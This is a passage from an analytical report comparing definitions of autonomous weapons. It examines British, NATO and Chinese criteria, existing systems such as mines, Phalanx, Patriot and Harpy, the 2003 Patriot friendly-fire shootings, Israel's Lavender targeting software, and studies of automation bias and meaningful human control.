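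In an April 2024 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, understood the government to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous". NATO's terminology database applies the word to a system that decides and acts to accomplish desired goals within defined parameters, drawing on acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of its situation. Such a system follows an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action. Lord Browne complained that the definition's important terms, even "parameters", were undefined.

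NATO's wording doesn't mention a human operator, so it too defines autonomy by the machine's decision-making. It sets a lower bar than the old British text, because a system can pursue goals without understanding anybody's intentions. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) ranks the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary* first, NATO's terms second and British additions third as sources for definitions, so British officers should look up "autonomous" in the dictionary before turning to NATO's definition.

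The Labour government that took office in July 2024 has kept the emphasis on lawful use. Luke Pollard, then the armed forces minister, told the Commons in June 2025 that the country would use "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems", as Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records. He promised that all of this would comply with international humanitarian law and mentioned continuing UN talks on "lethal autonomy". Ministers do not appear to have adopted a definition since then. Britain once said that it had no autonomous systems and wanted none, and by 2025 it planned to use them. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because the word "autonomous" had lost its old official meaning in between.

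### China's five characteristics

China presented its own criteria in a position paper in April 2018 to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the body that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. A lethal autonomous weapon, in the Chinese account, should have at least five characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** It carries enough of a payload, and has the means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
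3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and abilities beyond what humans expected.

The second and third concern human input. The second is stricter than the American test because it covers the "entire process", not only selecting and engaging targets. For example, a drone might fly to an area, receive one course correction from its operator on the way, then find and attack a vehicle by itself. It would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Under the Chinese wording, the course correction arguably disqualifies it, even though the operator played no part in choosing the vehicle.

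The third characteristic excludes every weapon that a person can stop after launch. A human on the loop is therefore enough to keep a weapon out of the class, even with only half a second to react. Taken literally, the test doesn't cover whether that person would know that the weapon should be stopped.

Evolution is the only one of the five characteristics that clearly measures machine sophistication. It excludes anything that runs on fixed rules and probably also a classifier that engineers train once and then freeze, because the classifier doesn't expand its abilities while in use.

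Lethality concerns the weapon's physical effect, so it measures neither human input nor machine intelligence. Indiscriminate effect is harder to classify. It describes how the weapon behaves, but a more capable machine would normally be better at telling targets apart, so this condition tends to exclude sophisticated weapons, while the next one excludes simple ones. To meet both conditions, a weapon would have to learn in ways its makers never expected and still be unable to tell military targets from civilian ones.

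The following table applies the list to three weapons. The classifications are inferences from the Chinese wording.

| Characteristic | What it concerns | Ordinary anti-personnel mine | Air-defence gun with an operator who can stop it | Drone that learns in use, tells soldiers from civilians and can be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Physical effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human throughout | Human input | Yes | No | Yes, unless the power to recall it counts as control |
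| No termination | Human input | Yes | No | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | Behaviour towards targets | Yes | No | No |
| Evolution | Machine sophistication | No | No | Yes |

The mine comes closest, meeting four of the five characteristics, while the learning drone, which is much nearer to what people fear when they talk about killer robots, fails at least two. The paper calls the five characteristics basic ones that a definition should include, and it leaves room for more, each of which would make the class smaller. The drone might qualify if the list were read more loosely, as a sketch of a typical case.

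The narrowness of China's definition matters because China also said in April 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would barely constrain a military power, because no commander wants a weapon that he can't stop and that attacks regardless of its target, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Whether China chose the criteria for this reason can only be inferred. It may also sincerely believe that only such extreme weapons justify a new treaty.

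In 2022 China submitted another working paper, which divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable systems have the five characteristics China listed in 2018. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous, but they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law's principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

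This improves on the 2018 paper in one respect. The term "autonomous weapon" now covers systems that a person supervises, as it does in the United States, and the high bar applies only to unacceptable weapons. But many weapons fit neither the acceptable group nor the unacceptable one. The homing missile from the earlier example, which picks one of four warships after a ten-minute flight without communications, is not unacceptable, because it doesn't learn and doesn't attack indiscriminately. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it once it is in flight. Many of the weapons that governments argue about have only some of the characteristics of unacceptable weapons, and the Chinese scheme doesn't settle how to treat them.

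### Is a high bar worth having?

The best argument for a high bar is about responsibility. When a weapon follows known rules, the person who switches it on can know what it will do, and the law can hold her responsible for the result. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that the whole system of accountability rests on the assumption that the last person to issue a command is responsible, provided that the machine continues to behave predictably. A machine that interprets its orders, or learns new behaviour in the field, could break the link between the command and the result. On this view, such machines are new in that respect, and a definition that groups them with a 1980s ship's gun obscures this difference. A high bar also lets governments discuss a ban without worrying about their missile defences. By contrast, in a UK Parliament transcript, a witness who gave the Lords much the same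 definition as the Red Cross's accepted that it covers warships' air defences, protective weapons on tanks and even mines.

A weapon that follows fixed rules can still produce unpredictable results. The ministry conceded in the same 2011 discussion that predictability probably falls as missions and environments become more complex. A loitering munition might follow the rule "attack anything that looks like a tank," but the results depend on what drives beneath it. The high bar excludes such an automated weapon, even though its commander may be unable to predict what it will attack.

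Another objection is that these definitions cover almost no weapons. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, observed in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the Lords that the British definition seemed to cover only systems controlled by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. Article 36 had compared such weapons to "unicorns on rainbows". Defining a class with nothing in it isn't always a mistake. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had used them in war, and a ban is easier to agree on when nobody has to give anything up. But engineers knew how to build those lasers, whereas the ministry thought the weapons in the British definition might never exist, and nobody would want a weapon with the five Chinese characteristics. Weapons that choose their own targets by simpler means were already in service, and the public learned nothing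 about them from an assurance that covered only weapons meeting the definition.

A high bar can also direct attention to the wrong machines. A weapon that understood its commander's intentions would presumably recognize that she didn't want the postman shot. The crude gun with the weight threshold has no such understanding, yet the old British doctrine would not have classed it as autonomous.

Some weapons might eventually have met the British definition. In 2011 the ministry reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence, as distinct from clever automation, was 5 to 15 years away, or between 2016 and 2026. Large language models can now take an order in ordinary English, break it into steps and revise the plan when something goes wrong, but people disagree about whether this counts as understanding. If Britain had kept its definition, whether a weapon built around such a model was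 autonomous would depend on the answer, and its manufacturer could always argue that it was not, because the software was only following instructions.

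## Mines, air defences and radar-hunting munitions

The old British definition and the Chinese one exclude nearly every weapon that armies own, including several that attack without waiting for a human command. Measuring autonomy by human input and by machine intelligence gives sharply different results for four of these: the pressure mine, the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Patriot missile battery, and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars. Once activated, they need little or no human input, but their rules for attacking are short enough to write down.

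### How the four weapons work

The pressure mine is the simplest of these weapons, since it detonates whenever the weight on its plate falls within a set range. Human input ends when a soldier arms it. The mine explodes where the soldier placed it, but this may happen the same night or thirty years after the war.

Phalanx works by radar. Boulanin describes three checks that its computer makes on an object: whether it is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits. Written as a rule:

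fire if the object is approaching, its path meets the ship, and its speed is between *a* and *b*

The crew can adjust *a* and *b*. When several objects pass the checks, guns of this kind generally fire first at the most imminent threat. None of the checks identifies the object, so a damaged friendly aircraft approaching at the right speed on a collision course would pass them all. Many larger air-defence systems, but few close-in guns like Phalanx, have identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

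Phalanx can track objects up to 5.5 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 18 seconds. The gun has to detect it, check it and shoot it down in that time, and a sailor who wants to stop the gun has even less.

The land-based version of Phalanx shoots only at incoming projectiles, whereas the ship-based version can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin thinks the main reason is that a mistake on land is more likely to hit a bystander. The weapon's makers dealt with that risk by narrowing the list of targets, without changing the operator's role.

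A Patriot battery protects a much larger area, with a tracking range of about 80 kilometres. Its computer compares an object's speed and flight path with stored descriptions of threats and sends an IFF query. In one mode an operator must approve every launch, while in the other the battery fires by itself at whatever meets the criteria and an operator watches and can abort. Changing the mode leaves the sensors and classification criteria the same, as does connecting or disconnecting the guard's button in the earlier example.

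The Harpy grew out of Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israeli forces had defeated air defences with decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the signals that a radar transmits. The Harpy's crew gives it a search area and launches it. It flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then switches on a receiver and searches for transmissions:

attack if the signal matches a stored radar type and comes from inside the area

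These munitions may also have a list of priorities, so they look for a second type of target if they cannot find the first. The original Harpy can loiter for two hours and has no mode in which a person approves the attack. A radar's signal identifies the type of radar but does not show who is standing next to it.

| Weapon | What it senses | Rule | Last human act | Time and space before the strike | Class by human input |
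|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Weight on a plate | Detonate within a set weight range | Arming it and leaving | Minutes to decades; no distance at all | Autonomous on a literal reading |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Course and speed, by radar | Fire at anything on course to hit the ship within set speed limits | Switching on the mode | Seconds from detection, within about 5.5 km; longer from switching on | Autonomous, supervised |
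| Patriot | Course, speed and IFF reply | Engage whatever fits a stored threat and does not answer as a friend | Approving the launch, or switching on automatic mode | About a minute to decide in a 2003 case; tracking range about 80 km | Semi-autonomous or supervised, depending on the mode |
| Harpy | Radar transmissions | Attack a stored type of radar inside a set area | Launch | The flight out and up to two hours of loitering, anywhere in the area | Autonomous, unsupervised |

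### What each measure makes of them

All four weapons count as autonomous in at least one mode if autonomy is defined by human input, although the American directive does not apply to mines. The Patriot's class changes when an operator changes a setting, unless the directive's word "can" is read literally, in which case the Patriot is autonomous in every setting.

A definition based on machine intelligence excludes all four. They match readings against stored values, and none of them understands a commander's intentions, as the old British doctrine required, or learns in the field, as the Chinese criteria require. Boulanin reports that experts disagree about whether "autonomy" is the right word for the target-recognition software in existing weapons, since it cannot learn to recognise a new target type after launch. Phalanx ranks slightly above the mine in intelligence because predicting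 a path requires a simple model of how objects move. But its operating principle has not changed since Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War.

Requiring less intelligence would not help much. A definition might need to cover the Harpy, which searches for targets, but not the ship's gun, which waits for them. Intelligence cannot separate the two, because the Harpy's rule is no more sophisticated than the gun's and arguably less so. Human input separates them better, since a sailor can stop the gun but nobody can stop the Harpy.

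Governments have treated air defences and loitering munitions differently. By 2017 the Phalanx air defence system had 22 users, according to Boulanin. Britain, Germany and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that could attack by themselves, but cancelled their programmes. They did so partly because of cost and technical trouble, and partly because of the controversy over letting a machine choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

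### Counting such weapons in 2017

These figures come from a survey by Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They compiled a dataset of military systems with autonomous functions that were in use or under development in 12 large arms-producing countries. The dataset was not meant to be complete. Their material included industry guides, newspapers, company websites, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system, but did not always find them, and graded the reliability of what they had.

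By April 2017 the dataset contained 381 systems, of which 175 were definitely armed. At least 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting, and these divide into four groups:

| What the system does | Number |
|---|---|
| Finds targets, but a person decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helps a person find targets; unclear whether it can also attack by itself | 31 |
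| Finds targets for others and is unarmed (one uncertain case) | 24 |

The second group contains the 49 systems that select and engage targets by themselves. The survey's appendix lists 19 air-defence systems, 17 active protection systems (launchers on a tank that shoot down incoming rockets), 9 loitering munitions, 3 sentry guns and 1 experimental combat aircraft. Most are defensive, and loitering munitions were the only offensive type the researchers knew of in this group.

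The total of 49 counts models, so Phalanx is one entry however many ships carry it. It includes five cancelled loitering munitions and two sentry guns that reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over. Going by the status of each entry, only about 30 of the 49 were in service. According to a footnote to the figure, open sources were not enough to establish whether the target-recognition software was connected to automatic firing. That caveat fits the 31 unclear cases better, so it may be misplaced.

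In other ways the figure of 49 is too low, because it omits mines and guided munitions. The researchers left out guided munitions because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. Yet they describe one, the British Brimstone missile, which was already operational and could search an assigned area for armoured vehicles without a person choosing which one to hit.

The survey's count is now dated, and no newer one appears to exist on the same basis. Kayser (2022), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, chose ten examples for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots to show how varied such weapons had become. Conn (2025) calls autonomous capabilities "ubiquitous" in modern weapons, but counts navigation and obstacle avoidance among them, so the remark is little help in judging how many weapons choose their own targets.

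### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three men. The first case is better documented, mostly because the Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such a missile would home in on the battery's radar, much as a Harpy does. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000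 feet and instantly killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the computer's classification of the Tornado and the aircraft's destruction. That time would include both the crew's decision and the missile's flight. The inquiry's summary does not specify the battery's firing mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile. If so, a human was in the loop and approved the wrong target.

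The computer had applied its rule correctly. Its programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many models available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The breadth of the matching criteria matters a lot when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery during a campaign and the enemy fires two anti-radiation missiles at it. If broad criteria wrongly match one friendly flight in 1,000, the crew will see the missile symbol 12 times, and 10 of the 12 will be friendly aircraft. With tighter criteria that match one in 10,000, the crew would see one false alarm and the two real missiles. The symbol looks the same in both cases,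 so a crew that doesn't know the error rate can't tell how far to trust it.

IFF was supposed to catch such errors, but it can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the cockpit instruments did not show, most likely in its power supply. The battery could send only the encrypted query, because nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using.

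The crew's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation and lists it as a contributory factor. Here the word describes people working without their usual links to headquarters, which is neither of the meanings this report compares.

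Training made the problem worse. The army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Press reports at the time, including one in the AI Incident Database, described the crew as inexperienced. The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". But the inquiry found that they were fully trained, which is more worrying than inexperience because it means they did roughly what the army had prepared them to do.

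The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder and says that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors because they were not strong enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

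The second shooting came in early April. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot brought it down and killed him. According to a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. This suggests that extra people are a weak safeguard if they all see the same wrong classification. The conclusion does not establish whether an operator launched the missile or the battery fired in automatic mode, or how long anyone had to react.

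MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) mentions a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

Two shootings in one campaign cannot show how often Patriots make mistakes, or whether people would have done better without the computer. People made the mistake in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner they took for an attacking fighter. Boulanin cites reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown it climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers were under stress and already believed that they were under attack. They should have trusted the computer, which the crew over Kuwait should have doubted in their own case. Both crews decided to fire, so a rule that merely requires a human decision would not have prevented either disaster.

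The problem persisted with later equipment. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Do mines belong in the class?

Mines, Phalanx and the Harpy all match sensor readings against a preset range. Phalanx reacts to whatever passes its checks, and the Harpy to whatever matches its stored signals. People who leave mines out of discussions of autonomous weapons often feel that a mine only goes off and doesn't *select* anyone. But if such matching is not selection, Phalanx and the Harpy don't select targets either, and the usual definition would cover very little that exists.

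Scharre argues that a mine is predictable, but this is true only of how the device works, not of who it will hit. A Harpy's crew can find out roughly which radars are likely to be transmitting in an area over the next two hours, but a soldier who buries a mine cannot know who will walk there in thirty years. The last person to act therefore knows less about the eventual target with an old minefield than with a Harpy.

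A better reason to leave mines out is that treaties already cover them. A protocol to the CCW restricts their use, and the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines for its member states. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could reasonably decide not to reopen those agreements, but that decision would not settle whether a mine meets the definition.

The exemption would also need careful wording. An exemption for "mines" would cover the American Mark 60 CAPTOR, an "encapsulated torpedo mine" that is one of Boulanin's examples of munitions. It waits underwater until its sonar detects a suitable vessel, then releases a torpedo that chases the vessel. Although it is called a mine, it works more like a homing missile that nobody has to launch. An exemption for weapons that the mine treaties already ban or restrict might not cover it, since the Ottawa ban applies only to anti-personnel mines.

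### Why states want existing defences left out

Governments have practical reasons for keeping their air defences out of any ban. Boulanin found automatic air-defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, so a broad prohibition would require nearly half the world's governments to give up such systems. Operators also often have no time to approve each shot. Active protection systems on tanks allow the least time. One with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, and at least one system reacts in under a millisecond. The crew can switch such a system off but cannot supervise individual shots.

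These systems also save the lives of the people they protect. Israel reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks carried the Trophy system, than in Lebanon in 2006. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties. The American military was more hesitant about active protection systems, partly because many fire explosive rounds that could injure civilians or friendly soldiers nearby.

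Boulanin expected most states and campaigners to find the majority of existing systems unproblematic, and suggested that diplomats discuss why. The likely reason is that these weapons usually shoot at objects, they stay with the ship or base they protect, each engagement is short, and someone can switch them off. Only the last of these features concerns human input, and none concerns machine intelligence.

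An exemption for "existing" weapons would therefore be a poor substitute for one that names these features. It would cover the Harpy, which has existed since 1994 at the latest. A manufacturer could also keep the name of an old gun while replacing the software that picks its targets.

"Defensive" is also too broad a category. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, guards air bases and other fixed sites, and can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. It recognises people chiefly by heat and movement, so it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Its maker originally designed it to do everything by itself, including warning intruders through a loudspeaker. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and fire manually. The company says every customer now uses that mode. These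 buyers evidently did not think a defensive purpose was enough to justify letting the gun fire at people by itself.

The American exemption for supervised defences that target only equipment comes closer to the right criteria. But a crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment, so a Patriot battery in its supervised mode would fit the exemption fairly well. Stricter wording could limit the exemption to uncrewed targets such as missiles and rockets. The weapon would still have to recognise those targets correctly, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait mistakenly believed they were firing at a missile.

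## Targeting software that leaves the approval to a person

Phalanx and the Harpy follow simple rules and need nobody's approval to attack. But in some targeting software, a learned model proposes targets and a person has to approve each strike, as with the gun in the gate example that has a trained classifier and a guard's button. The real case with the most public detail is Israel's use of two programs, Lavender and Gospel, in the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

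### Lavender and Gospel

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with software that generates targets. By their account, Lavender estimates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

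The army trained the program on data about known members of these groups so that it learned which features they had in common. It then searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

The investigation takes its examples of features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a very similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Civilians in a war zone also lose phones and move house, so such a program could mistake them for militants. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's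 name.

The length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold and whom it counted as a Hamas operative. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said it peaked at 37,000 people. He said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran out.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers act on the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. For alleged junior members, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, which was enough to tell a male voice from a female one. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a target entered his family's home, and the air force bombed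 him there.

The 10% error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could easily have been from 7% to 14%. More importantly, the figure applies only to the threshold at which the army measured it. Suppose that Lavender at first marks 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. The army then lowers the threshold, which adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, 30% of them wrongly. Now 7,100 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 19%, are mistakes, though people may still quote the rate as 10%. This breakdown is invented, but lowering the threshold of any classifier that works at all tends to increase the share of mistakes among the people it marks.

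Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings instead of people. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the army said Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and the army credited AI with selecting many of them. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarises, claimed that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". There seem to be no public figures for its error rate or for the time officers spend on each building, so Lavender is the better test case.

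The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. It replied to +972 and, at greater length, to the Guardian, in a statement that it published on its website.

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| **What Lavender does** | Rates almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they are to be a militant | It is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence; the army uses no AI that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
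| **Status of the output** | In practice a list of people to attack, 37,000 at its peak | Not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack |
| **Human check** | For junior suspects, whether the target is male; 20 seconds in one officer's case | An analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| **Civilians nearby** | In the first weeks, a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 deaths per junior suspect | An individual assessment for each target |

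Both accounts of the human check could be true, because the army describes its directives while the officers describe what they did. But the accounts contradict each other on what the software is. The army's position on that point is hard to reconcile with a lecture one of its colonels gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage that +972 obtained, he describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, although he also stresses that people make the final decisions.

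The officers' accounts are also open to doubt. One officer claimed that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two, while others dated the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the army can't have relied on the lists in this way for very long. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge them unless the army gives access to its systems. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% are therefore testimony, and the 20-second figure comes from a single officer.

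### The Iran campaign of 2026

Much less is clear about how the United States used AI in its 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper on the treaty talks in Geneva, reports have linked the American use of military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. The group cites a March Bloomberg article about the US military's reliance on AI to speed up its operations there. It doesn't name a program or strike, or give an error rate or approval time.

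The reports make it likely that AI helped American forces work faster, but they do not establish that software chose the targets or that a better human check would have prevented the harm. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions doesn't settle either question, since B. was also in the loop.

### Is this a failure of the measure?

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the American or Red Cross definition, because a person has to act before anybody drops a bomb. Three of the officers said that the army used only unguided bombs, among the least autonomous weapons in its arsenal, against junior suspects, to save the more expensive guided ones. Judged by sophistication, however, Lavender is well ahead of Phalanx or the Harpy, because it learned its criteria from data and works with probabilities.

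Critics can argue that a measure with this result has failed. Leaving aside the separate check on civilian casualties, the decision rule for a strike is:

strike if the rating is above the threshold and *h* = 1

As before, *h* = 1 means that a person has approved. But if the officer approves every target with a male voice and no others, the rule is really:

strike if the rating is above the threshold and the voice is male

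A program could easily check the voice as well. If it replaced B., the system would select people by itself, but the same people would die. A definition that puts these two systems in different classes seems to depend on a formality. It also lets armies easily get around any future treaty by keeping an officer at the end of the process and giving him too little time to disagree.

The usual reply is that decision-support software is a different problem and needs different rules. Stop Killer Robots, which would have reason to use the term broadly, mentions Gaza and Iran under "military AI more broadly" and keeps "autonomous weapons" for systems like those in Ukraine. One reason for the separation is that the category of software like Lavender has no clear boundary. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that any information a person assesses may influence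 the decision. If a program that ranks suspects is part of an autonomous weapon, it is hard to explain why a searchable database or an annotated satellite photograph is not.

Another reason is that people made many of the decisions that killed civilians in Gaza. According to the officers, commanders chose to treat every junior member as a target, to bomb them at home and to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each. Classifying Lavender as an autonomous weapon would not have changed those orders, and clerks could have compiled the target lists by hand, though more slowly. B. preferred the software to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

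The reply is right about where to draw the line, because the CSIS proposal to treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system would cover a great deal of ordinary intelligence work. But the software's speed matters. The army could hardly have adopted a policy of attacking tens of thousands of junior members if officers had still had to build each case by hand, as they did in earlier wars. The reply also helps only if somebody writes the different rules. These might require a new accuracy test whenever the threshold changes, or a record of the evidence an officer looked at before approving a strike. Until such rules exist, keeping Lavender out of the definition leaves it to the general law of armed conflict.

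### Experiments on automation bias

Whether an approval is a formality depends partly on how people treat a machine's advice. They may rely on it too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that in Russia and China they covered only people in cities. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, a task similar to the one the Patriot crews got wrong in 2003.

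All participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit, and learned after each whether they had been right. Ten real rounds followed, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. After their first answer, most received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training, and randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants in a control condition got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

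People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds and there were only two possible answers, so it must have contradicted the participant about half of the time. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in roughly 46% of those cases.

Most of the differences between groups were modest:

| Comparison, for AI advice | Share who switched |
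|---|---|
| Lowest, middling and highest background in AI | 20%, 25% and 16% |
| Lowest, middling and highest familiarity with AI | 19%, 29% and 22% |
| No practice rounds correct, all five correct | Over 25%, 18% |

Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, and making the task harder raised it by about 3.5. People deferred most to advice from a well-trained human analyst, but they preferred a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained analyst.

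Horowitz and Kahn interpret the rise and fall with AI background as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts are more balanced. The switching rates alone don't prove that experts are more balanced. The best-informed people switched less (16%) than beginners did (20%), so they might be even more averse to AI. The better evidence is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy with which they used the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

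A bigger limitation is that switching is not the same as automation bias, since an adviser is meant to help people correct wrong answers. The participants also had good reason to want help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when chance would give 2.5. The study shows that people often defer to advice on a task they are bad at, and how this varies with what they know, but it is weaker evidence that they defer too much.

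It also differs from B.'s work, and may understate the problem, because the participants had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas B. saw Lavender's answer first and never had to form his own opinion. He also had to get through dozens of targets a day while commanders demanded more. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because relatively junior staff do this kind of identification, but they accept that future studies should test people who work in national security. Training could change the results in either direction, given that the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system.

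### What makes human control meaningful

If a person's presence guarantees so little, a rule could also set requirements for what the person contributes. This is the idea behind "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) explains it with an example from Peter Asaro. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

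It is difficult to decide how much more than this to require. Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive act by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the result. ICRAC went further in 2014, asking that the commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard, because soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult and cannot call back even a weapon as simple as a thrown rock.

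They preferred to start from weapons that people already accept, such as air-to-air missiles and automatic ship defences, and ask what human control over them has in common. They arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
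3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

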